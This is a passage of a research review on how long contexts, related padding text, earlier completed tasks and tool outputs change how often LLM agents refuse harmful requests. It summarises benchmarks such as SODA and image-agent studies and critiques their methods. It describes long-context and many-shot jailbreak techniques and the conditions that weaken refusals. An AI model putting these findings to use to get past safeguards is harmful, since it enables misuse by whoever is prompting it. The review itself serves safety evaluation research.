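### Related and unrelated text

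Shah and colleagues conclude that context length is itself a primary cause of weaker safety. But when they gave Llama-3.1-8B unrelated text of various lengths, attack success changed much less than it did with related text. If length alone were enough to weaken safety, both kinds of text should have had similar effects.

In this comparison, the unrelated text was web-page code and the related text was ordinary prose, so some of the difference could come from the format. The earlier tests with fetched web pages avoided this problem by using real pages of equal length, and a related page still lowered the chance of a refusal far more than an unrelated one. Together, these results are good evidence that closely related text weakens refusal in small chat models.

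The padding that Hadeliya and colleagues used gives a different order. GPT-4.1-nano's harm score was highest with fiction, followed by encyclopedia and textbook material on the category of harm, then random tokens, and lowest with descriptions of other tasks. Unrelated fiction thus left the agent more harmful than related text did. Several things could account for this:

- The related material matched only the broad category. A passage about propaganda, for instance, served for disinformation tasks in general, whereas Shah and colleagues used text on the subject of each particular request.
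- GPT-4.1-nano refused only about 5% of tasks to begin with, so related text had almost no refusals to remove. The ranking may mainly show which kinds of padding made the agent less able to work.
- The other tasks in the last kind of padding included harmful ones, and the prompt told the agent to ignore them. A low score could mean that the agent confused the tasks or that the extra harmful requests made it more cautious.

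The kind of padding made no clear difference for Grok 4 Fast. The model refused so often that its harm scores stayed close to those without padding, until its performance collapsed with every kind of padding.

Related text can even help a system that only detects harm. *LongGuard* (2026) tested 15 open safety classifiers, which are models that label text as safe or unsafe, by hiding harmful passages in longer texts. The classifiers caught more of the harmful passages when the surrounding text was on the same topic than when it was random. The average gap was between about 2 and 4 percentage points, depending on length, and only one classifier caught fewer with related text. *LongGuard* describes this as priming, meaning that text about a risky subject makes the classifier more sensitive to risk. However, a classifier does not have to answer the request, whereas a chat model might detect the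 same warning signs and still treat the related text as a legitimate context for its answer.

### What happens when the request comes last

Shah and colleagues suggest that applications handling long documents should place the user's request at the end. Their results support choosing that position over the others they compared, for the models they tested. The results do not show that long text before a request is harmless, and another study found that it can also weaken refusals.

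In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied attacks that fill a context with examples of an assistant answering harmful questions, to find out which features of the examples mattered. They took 50 harmful requests that every Llama and Qwen model they tested had refused, and put up to 128,000 tokens of text before each one. Harmless questions and answers worked about as well as harmful ones, and worked better in the Llama models. Ordinary prose and meaningless filler also raised attack success.

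Adding more text did not always weaken refusals. When the added text was questions and answers, attack success typically peaked at 500 to 1,000 tokens, fell as the text grew longer, and rose again near the maximum length. When it was prose, the first peak came later, between about 4,000 and 16,000 tokens. An experiment that tested only one or two lengths could have found a rise, a fall or no change in the same model.

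These results seem to conflict with the finding that the subject of the text matters. Kim and colleagues varied the subject of the harmful examples and saw little difference, and even filler with no subject had an effect. But most of their runs began with an instruction that pushed the model toward complying. With a neutral instruction, the models largely resisted until the context approached its maximum length. The added text may therefore have weakened refusals in models already pushed toward complying, which is a different test from placing harmless text beside a plain request.

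Long text before a request could also matter, even though the request stays close to the point where the model decides, because it separates the request from standing safety instructions, which usually come at the very start. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, tested this with small open models by inserting passages from books between a safety instruction and a later jailbreak. The instruction protected the models well at short distances, but its benefit shrank as the inserted text grew. Eventually, models with the instruction did worse than models with the same padding and no instruction.

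### Comparing the two results on position

Hadeliya and colleagues also varied the position of the padding, using random tokens with GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast. The agents' harm scores fell more slowly when the padding came before the task than when it came after. Taken at face value, this means that agents did more harm with the request last, whereas Shah and colleagues found more harm with the request first.

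The harm score also rises when an agent is better able to do the work, so it can't show how refusals changed, and Hadeliya and colleagues report no refusal rates by position. They suggest that an agent is more capable when its task description is close to the steps it must carry out, because training rarely requires a model to attend across very large gaps.

That explanation would also reconcile the two studies. An AgentHarm task needs several tool calls, often in a set order, so an agent that loses track of its instructions loses much of its score. The random padding ran to 200,000 tokens, and both agents were performing poorly well before that. Shah and colleagues tested position at 20,000 tokens with requests that mostly needed a single written answer. Their models could still answer when the request came first, so weaker refusals led to more harm. When the request was in the middle, Qwen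 lost track of it, and harm fell even though refusals were at their lowest.

The two agents that Hadeliya and colleagues used for this comparison were also poorly suited to detecting a loss of refusals. GPT-4.1-nano refused few harmful tasks to begin with, and Grok 4 Fast could complete almost no tasks at the lengths where its refusals had fallen most. A better test would use an agent that refuses perhaps half of the harmful tasks in a short context and can still complete benign ones in a long context. It would report refusals and benign scores separately for each position.

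The evidence so far that an early request is harder to refuse comes from Llama-3.1-8B, from Qwen2.5-7B, where the results for the middle position complicate the pattern, and less directly from the GPT-4o browser agent. Hadeliya and colleagues neither confirm nor contradict it, but they show that position affects whether an agent can do its job. Tests of refusal need to control for this effect.

### Newer models

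Neither study tested models released after September 2025, and the open models that Shah and colleagues tested date from 2024. Tests of later models have mostly found smaller effects, but none fully replicates either study.

He and Li (2026) came closest to repeating the experiment by Shah and colleagues, whose method they used as a baseline in *For Research Purpose Only*. On 80 HarmBench requests, the method never succeeded against GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Pro or Kimi-K2.5, and it succeeded 1% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5. Against Qwen2.5-7B, which Shah and colleagues had also tested, it succeeded 30% of the time, compared with 42.5% in the original study.

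Length may explain part of that gap, because He and Li used only about 3,000 tokens per attempt, including the response, while Shah and colleagues used 20,000 in their tests of position. The low rates on newer models therefore show that a short stretch of related text no longer gets past their refusals, but not what 20,000 or 200,000 tokens would do. The tests were also run in chat, without an agent.

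Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested longer contexts in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*. As a control for a different experiment, they placed each of 100 openly harmful requests at a random point in unrelated text from books, then ended with a neutral question that called for an answer to the request. Across 15 models, the average share of safe responses was 100% with no book text, 96% with 16,000 tokens and 95% with 64,000.

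Much of that decline comes from one model, Gemini 3 Flash, which fell from 100% to 72% and then to 55%. The other 14 models still averaged 97% at the greatest length. Six of the 15, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave only safe responses at 64,000 tokens. New models can therefore still be vulnerable to long text, though not all of them are.

The test's results look reassuring partly because Fu and colleagues counted every response as safe unless it fully met the harmful request, so a model that failed to find the request would pass. This could matter for gpt-oss-20b, which answered 95% of equivalent benign requests correctly without book text but only 75% with 64,000 tokens of it. The book text was also unrelated to the requests, and unrelated text had less effect in the earlier work. The test doesn't match either the request-first or the request-last arrangement, because the harmful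 request was inside a document while the user's own question was neutral.

For recent agents, the closest evidence is a small test in *CyberDualEval*. GPT-5.6 Terra worked through cybersecurity tasks in three phases: analyzing a vulnerability, demonstrating it and building an exploit. The agent either started each phase with a fresh context or kept everything from the earlier phases. Over 50 tasks, keeping the context lowered the rate of correct refusals by 3.9 percentage points and left the rate of correct compliance unchanged. A difference of that size could easily be chance, and the benchmark's developers say the comparison needs more runs, tasks and models. The extra context also recorded the agent's own earlier work on the same problem, rather than unrelated text such as random tokens or passages from books.

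## Is a harmful request refused less often after a series of completed tool tasks?

A working agent's context fills up with tasks it has completed, rather than random tokens or book passages. Sun and colleagues found that all seven of their models were least safe when the harmful request came first, and became safer after completing ordinary tasks. The researchers call this the cold-start safety gap. It is the opposite of what we would expect if long sessions weakened refusals.

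### The SODA benchmark

Their benchmark, Safety Over Depth for Agents (SODA), simulates 16 settings where an agent might work, including a bank account, an email inbox, a clinic's patient records and a smart home. Each setting has three to eight tools and five scenarios. Each scenario has 20 ordinary tasks and five harmful requests, or 400 harmful requests in all.

In the bank setting, for example, the agent might check the balance, list April's transactions and pay an electricity bill of $118.75. The user then asks it to set up recurring payments into a Ponzi scheme. The agent actually carries out the earlier tasks by calling tools, and the simulated bank returns results and updates its records. Each new task arrives only after the agent has given a final answer to the previous one.

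Sun and colleagues presented each harmful request at eight depths, after 0, 1, 3, 5, 7, 10, 15 or 20 ordinary tasks. None of those tasks had anything to do with safety. Because a scenario has only 20 of them, an agent at depth 20 has done them all, and repeated runs at that depth differ mainly in the order. The table gives the safety rate, in percent, averaged over three runs:

| Model | First request | After 1 task | After 5 | After 10 | After 20 |
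|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.7 | 38.8 | 55.1 | 56.3 | 57.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 23.6 | 46.2 | 53.2 | 59.7 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.1 | 45.6 | 57.6 | 67.5 | 72.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 59.1 | 62.2 | 74.8 | 78.8 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 53.1 | 60.2 | 62.8 | 65.7 | 67.4 |
| Gemma4-4B | 61.8 | 67.7 | 72.0 | 74.8 | 75.0 |
| Gemma4-26B | 82.9 | 87.7 | 90.0 | 89.5 | 91.8 |

The gains range from 9 to 52 percentage points, far more than the variation between runs. They are more even in relative terms. The share of requests that ended in harm fell by about half in five models and by about a third in the other two, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma4-4B. After 20 tasks, Llama-3.1-8B still complied with 42% of the harmful requests.

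In five of the models, the first completed task produced between 45% and 64% of the total improvement. In Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-30B, it produced only 5% and 16%, and the rest built up gradually.

### Which part of the history matters

To find the cause, Sun and colleagues rebuilt the history with parts of it replaced. In some versions they kept the real task requests but replaced the agent's side with a stock reply such as "Sure, I can help", with unrelated random text, or with nothing. In others they kept the agent's real responses and replaced the requests, or replaced both. These are the changes in safety rate between depth 0 and depth 20, in percentage points, as Sun and colleagues report them for four of the models, with the average over all seven:

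| Requests | Agent's responses | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Real | +52 | +38 | +28 | +14 | +25 |
| Real | Stock reply | +85 | +61 | +28 | +17 | +34 |
| Real | Random | +87 | +56 | +41 | +23 | +37 |
| Real | Empty | +44 | +51 | +28 | +6 | +24 |
| Random | Real | +54 | +2 | +17 | +20 | +17 |
| Empty | Real | +36 | +24 | +13 | +13 | +15 |
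| Random | Random | +64 | +12 | −6 | +24 | +15 |
| Empty | Empty | +16 | +33 | −8 | +12 | +6 |

The history in the last row contains only the markers that show whose turn it is. Adding just the real requests to that history raised the average gain by about 17 points, while adding just the agent's real responses raised it by about 8. Sun and colleagues conclude that the requests are the main driver.

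The table also counts against two simpler explanations. Context length alone does not seem to explain the gain in safety, because a history of requests with empty responses produced almost the same gain on average as a real session, though it is much shorter. Consistency also does not seem to make an agent that has said yes twenty times say yes again, because a history containing only agreement made the agents safer than real work did.

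The results behind these averages vary considerably between models, and no single ingredient accounts for the gain in all of them. The two Qwen3 models fit the researchers' conclusion well, becoming slightly less safe when both requests and responses were random or empty, and much safer when the requests were real. But Qwen3.5-9B gained more from random requests and responses than from real work, and Llama-3.3-70B gained 33 points from an empty history but only 2 from its own real responses paired with random requests.

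### Did the agents simply stop using tools?

An agent that no longer calls tools can't send money to a fraudster, so its safety rate will rise even if it's no better at recognizing fraud. Sun and colleagues' measure could mislead in this way because it counts harmful actions, not refusals.

Sun and colleagues also tested the agents on API-Bank, a set of 207 harmless tasks that each require a correct tool call. After 20 stock replies, Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 79% to 50% and Qwen3-30B's from 88% to about 65%. The researchers think the models learn from the history that a sentence of plain text is enough to deal with a task. After stock replies, Llama-3.1-8B had a safety rate of about 90% on SODA, compared with 58% after real work, but some of that difference is probably because the model had become less likely to act on any request.

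After 20 real tasks, average scores on two tests of ordinary tool use, API-Bank and BFCL Multi-Turn, stayed within one point of their starting values. BFCL Multi-Turn has 200 longer tasks, graded by the final state of the simulated environment. No model lost more than about 3 points on either test. A general reluctance to use tools therefore can't explain a 25-point gain in safety.

It doesn't fully explain the gain from stock replies either. Llama-3.3-70B became 61 points safer with them while losing only 2 points on API-Bank and 3 or 4 on BFCL.

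An agent might still do the plainly innocent tasks in API-Bank and BFCL while becoming warier of anything sensitive, harmful or not. The benign versions of AgentHarm's tasks would be a better check, since they cover the same topics as the harmful ones. Sun and colleagues preferred API-Bank and BFCL because they are harder and more realistic. That makes them good tests of whether an agent can still work, but they don't show whether it has become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones or just more cautious.

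### The same test on AgentHarm and Agent Safety Bench

Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment on two benchmarks by other teams, adding as many as 20 ordinary tasks suited to each. The average safety rate rose by 23 points on AgentHarm's 176 public samples and by 8 points on the 2,000 tasks of Agent Safety Bench, where the harm is often less explicit. Every model's safety rate rose on both. They scored Agent Safety Bench with its own judge, a model trained for that purpose, so the direction of the result doesn't depend on Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge or on the SODA requests.

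The size of the effect is less certain. On Agent Safety Bench, every model was still below 60% after 20 tasks. The stricter judge and the subtler requests could each have made the gain smaller, and the experiment changed both at once.

The finding about requests also holds only partly on the other benchmarks. On SODA, a history of real requests with empty responses lowered safety by 24 points, compared with 25 for real work. The drops were 14 points compared with 23 on AgentHarm, and 2 compared with 8 on Agent Safety Bench. With empty responses, one model, Qwen3.5-9B, fell 16 points on AgentHarm, from 65% safe to 49%. The agent's own actions in earlier tasks seem to matter more on these two benchmarks than on SODA.

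On AgentHarm, Llama-3.1-8B's safety rate rose from 35% to 78% after a series of completed tool tasks. Rodríguez and colleagues found that the same model refused 94% of AgentHarm's harmful requests when it had no tools. The comparison is rough because the measures and sets of requests were not identical, but the figures suggest that completed tasks restore part of the safety the model loses when it is given tools, without making it safer than it was as a chatbot. This would also explain why the gains are so large in the Llama models, which have the most safety to regain.

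### Hidden states and the "agent persona"

Sun and colleagues also recorded the models' internal activations at the first token of the reply to each harmful request at each depth. They reduced the activations to the two dimensions in which they varied most and plotted each case as a point, colored by whether the agent went on to act safely. A straight line separated safe from unsafe cases with more than 90% accuracy. At depth 0 most points lay on the unsafe side, but as depth increased, points for the same requests crossed the line, many of them by depth 10.

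The accuracy is higher than always guessing "safe" would give, at least for the two models that the paper discusses most. That guess would be right about 59% of the time for Qwen3-4B and 71% for Gemma4-4B. So the activations contain information about what the agent is about to do, and that information changes with depth.

But the crossing adds less evidence than it seems to. The researchers fitted the line to the outcomes, already knowing that more of them were safe at greater depths, so points had to cross the line as depth increased if it fit well. They also took the measurement at the first token of the reply. By then a model may have settled on opening with either a tool call or an ordinary sentence, so the "safe" side of the line could largely be the side where models answer in sentences. There is also no comparison with movement in random directions, which Rodríguez and colleagues used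 to show that a shift of this kind need not be specific to harm.

To show that the shift causes the safer behavior, researchers would have to change the activations directly and check whether the behavior changes too. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) reports this kind of experiment on a related question. Pushing Llama's activations toward a compliant persona cut refusals from 97.4% to 1.6%. Removing the persona direction at a late layer brought refusals back to 96.8%, while removing a random direction left them at 1.6%. Something like a persona can therefore control refusal in a chat model, but the experiment didn't involve tools or completed tasks.

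Sun and colleagues hypothesize that ordinary tasks gradually activate an "agent persona" in the model, which makes it more careful. Their experiments don't measure a persona. The hypothesis also needs an explanation for why the persona is missing at depth 0, when the model has already read in the system prompt and tool descriptions that it is an agent. And it fits poorly with the earlier finding that those same tool descriptions make models refuse less. If being treated as an agent makes a model less careful, it isn't obvious why a stronger agent persona would have the opposite effect.

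A better explanation might be that twenty helpful exchanges bring a model back toward its default assistant character, in which it learned to refuse. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured how far Qwen 3 32B had moved from that character after a role-playing prompt. The distance correlated moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with how often the model gave a harmful response on the next turn. This explanation is also a conjecture, but researchers could test it by measuring the same distance at each depth of SODA.

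### Other explanations for the gap

Part of the gap may arise because the first message is formatted differently from later ones. Meta's prompting guide for those models, *Llama 3.1*, shows a format that puts the tool descriptions in the user's first message, after an instruction to respond with a function call. If Sun and colleagues used this format, a harmful request at depth 0 would have arrived in the same message as an instruction to call a tool, while one sent after a completed task would have arrived in its own message.

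That would explain why the Llama models improved so much after one task, and why a single empty exchange raised Llama-3.3-70B's safety rate from 24% to 47%, as much as a single real task did. For Llama-3.1-8B, an empty exchange raised the rate by 10 points and a real task by 33, so the format could explain only part of that improvement. Meta also warns that the 8B model can't reliably hold a conversation with tool definitions in its prompt, so its 5.7% safety rate at depth 0 may not be representative of other agents. This explanation doesn't fit Qwen3-4B, which became slightly less safe after an empty exchange and improved only when the history contained real requests or its own real responses.

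The effect of a first message may not be specific to agents. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested nine closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in chat without tools. The target request asked for a negative opinion, such as which institution of a certain kind deserved a particular accusation. All nine models complied less often after first answering a neutral factual question on the same topic, with an average drop of 17.8 percentage points. Compliance fell from 24.7% to 0.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 29.3% to 10.8% for Claude Opus 5.

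An "agent persona" can't explain Jordan's result, because there was no agent. Still, giving an opinion about an institution is very different from committing fraud, and a model that declines to give an opinion isn't necessarily safer. The result is best read as evidence that one harmless exchange can make a model more reserved.

Another possibility is that whatever suppressed refusal at the start of the session has less effect as the session goes on. Tool descriptions usually come at the beginning, and each completed task puts more text between them and the next request. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, found a similar pattern in chat. They told seven models to play characters such as a vampire or HAL 9000, which at first made the models more likely to answer unsafe questions. Over more than 100 rounds of harmless conversation, the role-play faded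 and the models refused unsafe questions more often, moving toward the refusal rate of the same models without a role.

Applied to SODA, this account would reverse the effect of context dilution, because the material that loses influence would be what makes the agent compliant. The account fits the two Qwen3 models poorly, since they did not become safer when random text separated the tool descriptions from the request. In those models, the real requests and responses must have had some effect beyond adding distance.

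In SODA, the harmful request arrives as a new task, and all of these explanations have to take that into account. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer through its screen, suggests that models check for harm mainly when they first see a task and rarely check again while working on it. If so, the harmful request gets a fresh check no matter how much work came before it. This would explain why refusals don't have to fall as more tasks are completed, but not why they rise.

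### How long is a session of twenty tasks?

Sun and colleagues report depth as a number of tasks and give no token counts, so comparing their sessions with the padded contexts of other studies requires estimating their length. *AgentDoG2* (2026) reports that trajectories in one collection, ASSE-Safety, average about five messages, one or two tool calls and 470 tokens, which is roughly the size of a simple SODA task. Twenty tasks of that size would total 9,400 tokens. Some SODA tasks are longer because they take several rounds of tool calls or return more data, such as a month's transactions instead of a balance. But even if every task were three times as long, twenty would total only about 28,000 tokens.

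By this estimate, SODA may reach the 20,000 tokens at which Shah and colleagues compared positions, but not the 50,000 tokens or more at which Hadeliya and colleagues saw their largest changes. The two sets of results don't contradict each other, because an agent could become safer over its first 20 tasks and then less safe, or just less capable, over the next 200.

SODA's curves give little indication of what happens in longer runs. Between 10 and 20 tasks, six of the seven models gained less than 2.5 points and none declined, which looks more like a plateau than a peak. The longest conversations in *Persistent Personas?* reached 60,000 to 110,000 tokens, depending on the model, and models still refused more unsafe questions at the end than at the start. But the models in that comparison began with a role that had weakened their refusals, and none of them used tools. In the interview-style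 conversations, they also refused more safe questions over time.

The kind of history matters at least as much as the amount. SODA's tasks were all innocent and shared only a setting with the harmful request, as when an agent pays twenty bills and is then asked to join a Ponzi scheme. When the earlier messages push toward harm, the trend reverses. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), safety fell from nearly complete in the opening turns to about 45% by the eleventh level of depth. In the small *CyberDualEval* test, correct refusals also fell slightly when the agent kept its earlier work on the same problem.

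### Which agents were tested

All seven models have open weights, and the largest has 70 billion parameters. Sun and colleagues left out closed models because of cost, because they needed access to activations, and because providers' filters could have hidden the models' own behavior. They argue that the gap is probably general, since it appears in four model families from three developers.

That is reasonable evidence for the direction of the effect in open models of this size, but weaker evidence about the agents that most people use. Gemma4-26B, the safest of the seven at the start, had the smallest gain in points, and a model that already avoided harm in 98% of first requests could gain at most 2 points. Jordan's chat experiment suggests that closed models react to a harmless earlier exchange, but nobody has yet shown that a closed model with tools becomes less likely to carry out a harmful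 task after a series of ordinary ones.

If the gap holds more widely, it affects how to interpret most of the evidence on agent safety. AgentHarm and similar benchmarks put the harmful task first, the position where agents do worst in SODA. Their scores would then overstate how often an agent complies with a plain harmful request later in a session of innocent work. Sun and colleagues recommend that developers have an agent complete a few ordinary tasks before users get access to it.

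## Does the refusal weaken when tool outputs follow the harmful request?

Takehi and colleagues put the harmful request first, so the outputs of the agent's own tools followed it. Every model they tested refused less often when it had tools. Sun and colleagues instead put the request last, right before the agent's decision.

### Eleven models with and without image tools

Each test pairs a picture with a question that is harmful given what the picture shows, such as a photograph of a pickpocket and a question about how to do the same. The researchers took 7,937 pairs from three public benchmarks: MM-SafetyBench, VLSBench and HoliSafe. Each model answered first without tools and then as an agent with four tools. These could list what was in a picture, zoom in on part of it, read any text in it, and run code that the model wrote. The agent chose which tools to call, if any, and how often. The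 question and the original picture stayed in its context throughout.

Another model, GPT-5.2, judged the responses. These are the refusal failure rates, in percent, averaged over the three benchmarks:

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 28.5 | 36.9 | +8.4 |
| Qwen3.5 | 40.7 | 43.8 | +3.2 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 39.4 | 42.1 | +2.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 30.6 | 41.0 | +10.4 |
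| GLM-5V-Turbo | 38.7 | 51.3 | +12.6 |
| AdaReasoner | 66.3 | 71.2 | +4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6 | 39.8 | +5.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.1 | 31.4 | +4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.6 | 18.1 | +4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8 | 25.5 | +4.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.6 | 16.8 | +2.3 |

The average rose by 5.7 points, from 32.3% to 38.0%. The five closed models at the bottom of the table rose by 4.2 points on average and the six open ones by 7.0. Every model got worse on every benchmark, by between 0.4 points (Qwen3.5 on MM-SafetyBench) and 17.1 points (GLM-5V-Turbo on HoliSafe). The runs ended in May 2026, so they don't cover the newest models.

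Outcomes for individual requests changed in both directions. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 545 requests only when it had no tools and 214 only when it had them. For some models, these paired counts don't match the failure rates. Kimi-K2.6's failure rate on VLSBench rose by 16.8 points, but its paired counts imply a rise of about 7 if they cover the whole benchmark. Qwen3.5's failure rate on MM-SafetyBench rose by only 0.4 points, but the same calculation gives about 4. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size in any one model.

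The judge could also have affected the smaller differences. It agreed with human reviewers on 97 of 100 responses, but its instructions define a response as unsafe if it misses the risk and answers the request "or related content". A response that only describes the picture might fit that definition, and agents with tools often begin with such a description. Takehi and colleagues also didn't test any harmless requests, so their results can't show whether tools made the models worse at refusing harmful requests or just less cautious in general.

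The largest increase came from Agentic Vision, a Gemini 3 Flash mode in which Google supplies the tools. Doshi (2026), in *Introducing Agentic Vision in Gemini 3 Flash*, explains that the model writes code to crop, rotate or annotate a picture, and the system appends the new version to the context. Turning this mode on raised the model's failure rate from 33.1% to 48.2% (15.2 points before rounding). Refusals can therefore weaken outside the agent program that the researchers wrote. But the researchers couldn't see or control Google's tools, so they couldn't tell how much of the increase came from having the tools and how much from reading the tools' outputs.

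### Two explanations for the same failure

In one HoliSafe example, Qwen3-VL receives a picture of a door lock and a question about how to disable it. Without tools, the model refuses for safety reasons. With tools, it makes five calls and then explains how to disable the lock. By then, five rounds of its own tool calls and their results follow the question and picture in its context.

Takehi and colleagues offer two hypotheses about failures like this. The first, context dilution, is that the tool outputs obscure the question's harmful intent. The second, safety focus displacement, is that the model prioritizes reporting what the tools found over deciding whether it should help. In the lock example, summarizing five sets of results would keep the model from properly assessing the risk.

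Both explanations could be true, but they lead to different predictions. If dilution is the cause, failures should increase with the amount of material after the request, even if that material is dull. If displacement is the cause, a single detailed output could be enough to weaken the refusal, provided the model treats it as something it must report on.

Rodríguez and colleagues measured a loss before any tool had returned an output. Neither hypothesis explains that loss, so some of the 5.7 points may be unrelated to tool outputs.

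### Failures and the number of tool calls

To test context dilution, Takehi and colleagues took the requests that each model had refused without tools and grouped the agent's runs by number of tool calls. The failure rate was close to zero with no calls and rose steadily across the groups with one, two, and three or more calls. They report the same tendency in all the models.

However, the models chose how many calls to make. An agent that immediately refuses a harmful request makes no calls, so the group with no calls is bound to contain many refusals.

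Suppose an agent receives 100 harmful requests and refuses the 60 most obvious ones without calling a tool. For 20 less obvious requests, it makes one tool call to look at the picture, then answers 4 of them. For the 20 that seem most innocent, it makes three such calls and answers 10. Its failure rate rises from 0% with no calls to 20% with one and 50% with three. Yet the tool outputs may have had no effect, because the requests that led to more calls seemed more innocent from the start.

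Text models do choose their tool calls this way. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, gave seven open models a web address and a tool to fetch the page. When the user asked for a summary of the page, the models called the tool 95% to 100% of the time. When the user wanted to use the same page for something harmful, they called it 8% to 90% of the time, depending on the model. The two official Llama models never gave a harmful response without calling the tool first, so all their runs without a call were safe, regardless of any effect that reading a page might have had.

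Models sometimes call a tool and still refuse. Nawal and colleagues found a written refusal alongside about a third of the calls they recorded for harmful requests. A model can also help without calling a tool. Mistral-7B, for example, seldom fetched the page but answered most of the harmful requests from what it already knew. The decision to use a tool is therefore related to refusal, but how strongly depends on the model.

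Takehi and colleagues tried to make the groups comparable by including only requests that the model had refused without tools. This removes requests that the model would have answered anyway, but a single refusal doesn't show how consistently the model refuses a request. The analysis could include both a request that the model always refuses and one that it refuses only 60% of the time. The second request is more likely to lead to tool calls and also more likely to be answered.

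A stronger test would set the amount of tool output in advance. Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) did something close to this in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, using Llama-3.2-3B with a Wikipedia search tool. One version of the agent ran a single search and retrieved one document, while another ran up to four rounds of searching and retrieved ten documents in each. Most of the drop in refusals appeared with one document, and the larger amount lowered refusals only slightly more.

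That result is hard to explain by dilution alone, since 40 documents should dilute a request much more than one does. But the first step added a tool and instructions for using it along with the document, so the drop can't be attributed to the document alone. The model is also much smaller than most that Takehi and colleagues tested.

Hadeliya and colleagues also set the length themselves when they put padding after a task. Refusals rose in some models and fell in others. Failures increase steadily when models choose how many calls to make, but they did not in either of these experiments.

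### Repeating the request before the answer

The second test of context dilution repeats the original request just before the agent decides how to answer. Takehi and colleagues let the agent work until it produced a final answer, then discarded that answer. They added a new user message containing the original question and picture, blocked further tool calls and had the agent answer again. The message didn't mention safety or suggest that the question was a problem. If the agent had called no tools, they kept its first answer.

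This re-injection made all the tested models refuse more often. The paper reports an average decrease in the failure rate of 7.6% without specifying whether this is a relative change or a number of percentage points. The two readings lead to different conclusions:

| | Average failure rate |
|---|---|
| Without tools | 32.3% |
| With tools | 38.0% |
| With re-injection, if 7.6% is relative | 35.1% |
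| With re-injection, if 7.6% means points | 30.4% |

The figure is much more likely to be a relative change than a change in percentage points. A drop of that many points would have made the agents safer than the same models without tools, but the paper's conclusion describes the remedy as partial. The researchers also use percentages for relative changes elsewhere. On the relative reading, re-injection prevented failures on about 2.9% of requests, or half of the increase that came with tools.

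A second attempt alone would not produce this improvement. The researchers discarded refusals as well as harmful answers, so with no other change, chance would have turned some refusals into answers and some answers into refusals, leaving the average about the same.

But the second answer did respond to a new user message, and the model could no longer call tools. Either change could affect the answer even without the repeated question. A new message might prompt a fresh check for harm, as a new task may have done in Sun and colleagues' sessions. Blocking tools might also restore some refusals, since Rodríguez and colleagues found that telling a model to act with its tools lowered refusals beyond the effect of seeing the tools.

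Takehi and colleagues report no test with a neutral message, such as one asking the model to give its final answer. That message might have lowered failures by the same 2.9 points with tools blocked, so the experiment shows that the whole procedure helps, but not that repeating the question is the reason.

They also don't report what happens when the question is repeated to a model without tools. If repetition lowered failures just as much there, it would be a generally useful reminder, and its success with agents wouldn't be evidence that tool outputs had diluted the request.

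### How the final answers begin

To study safety focus displacement, Takehi and colleagues compared how a model's responses began for requests it refused both with and without tools. Without tools, 55.6% began with a direct refusal (which the researchers call a "direct answer"), 25.8% with a safety concern, and about 19% with a description of the picture. With tools, descriptions rose to 52.3%, while direct refusals fell to 37.4% and safety concerns to 10.3%.

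The categories are not entirely clear. The judge that labeled the sentences was instructed to group refusals with safety concerns and to label a sentence an "answer" if it engages with the user's request. If the judge followed those instructions, the 55.6% would not be direct refusals. The rise in descriptions doesn't depend on this distinction.

Differences in the prompts could be another, simpler reason that agents describe the picture more. Both conditions asked for a detailed description of the picture, but the prompt for agents also told them to analyze what each tool returned and bring everything together at the end, so an agent that opens with its findings is following its instructions.

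Every response in this comparison was a refusal, so it shows that tools change how models word their refusals, but not that tools make models refuse less often. An agent that describes a lock before declining to disable it has still refused. To test whether starting with a description makes refusal less likely, researchers could require some agents to start with a description and others to start with a decision about whether to help, then compare how often each group refuses.

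Takehi and colleagues' test of their prompts comes close to half of that experiment. They ran the five closed models with the full prompts and with minimal ones that didn't ask for a description. These are the average failure rates:

| Prompt | Without tools | With tools | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 22.0% | 25.8% | +3.8 |
| Full | 22.1% | 26.3% | +4.2 |

Asking the model for a description and a step-by-step analysis made almost no difference without tools and raised failures by only half a point with tools. Describing the picture therefore doesn't seem to be enough to override a refusal. The safety focus displacement explanation could still be right if only tool results, and not the model's own observations, distract the model.

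The researchers ran this test to check whether their prompts had caused the loss of refusals, and it is good evidence that the long, structured wording did not. But it doesn't separate the effect of having tools from the effect of being told to use them. The minimal prompt for agents includes the instruction "Use tools to answer", while the version without tools is just a request to answer questions about images. Adding a condition with optional tools would have shown how much that instruction matters.

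### A zoom tool that does nothing

Another possible explanation is that the tools change what the model sees. Zooming in on a lock, for example, might cut out the burglar standing next to it. To test this, Takehi and colleagues gave agents only the zoom tool and compared it with a fake version that always returned the original picture. Failure rates were 34.0% with the real tool and 34.2% with the fake one.

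This is strong evidence that when zooming weakens refusals, new visual detail is not the cause. The evidence is weaker for the other three tools, which mostly return text, because a list of objects or a passage of recognized text could affect a model differently from a second picture.

The control also doesn't vary the amount of output. Both versions add a tool call, a short confirmation and a picture to the context, so both could dilute the request about equally. To test the effect of volume, the researchers would have needed to compare a tool that returns almost nothing with one that returns a lot.

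*A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that attaching a blank image to a request made some models refuse more readily and others less. Real and fake zooms could therefore have had similar effects simply because each added another image.

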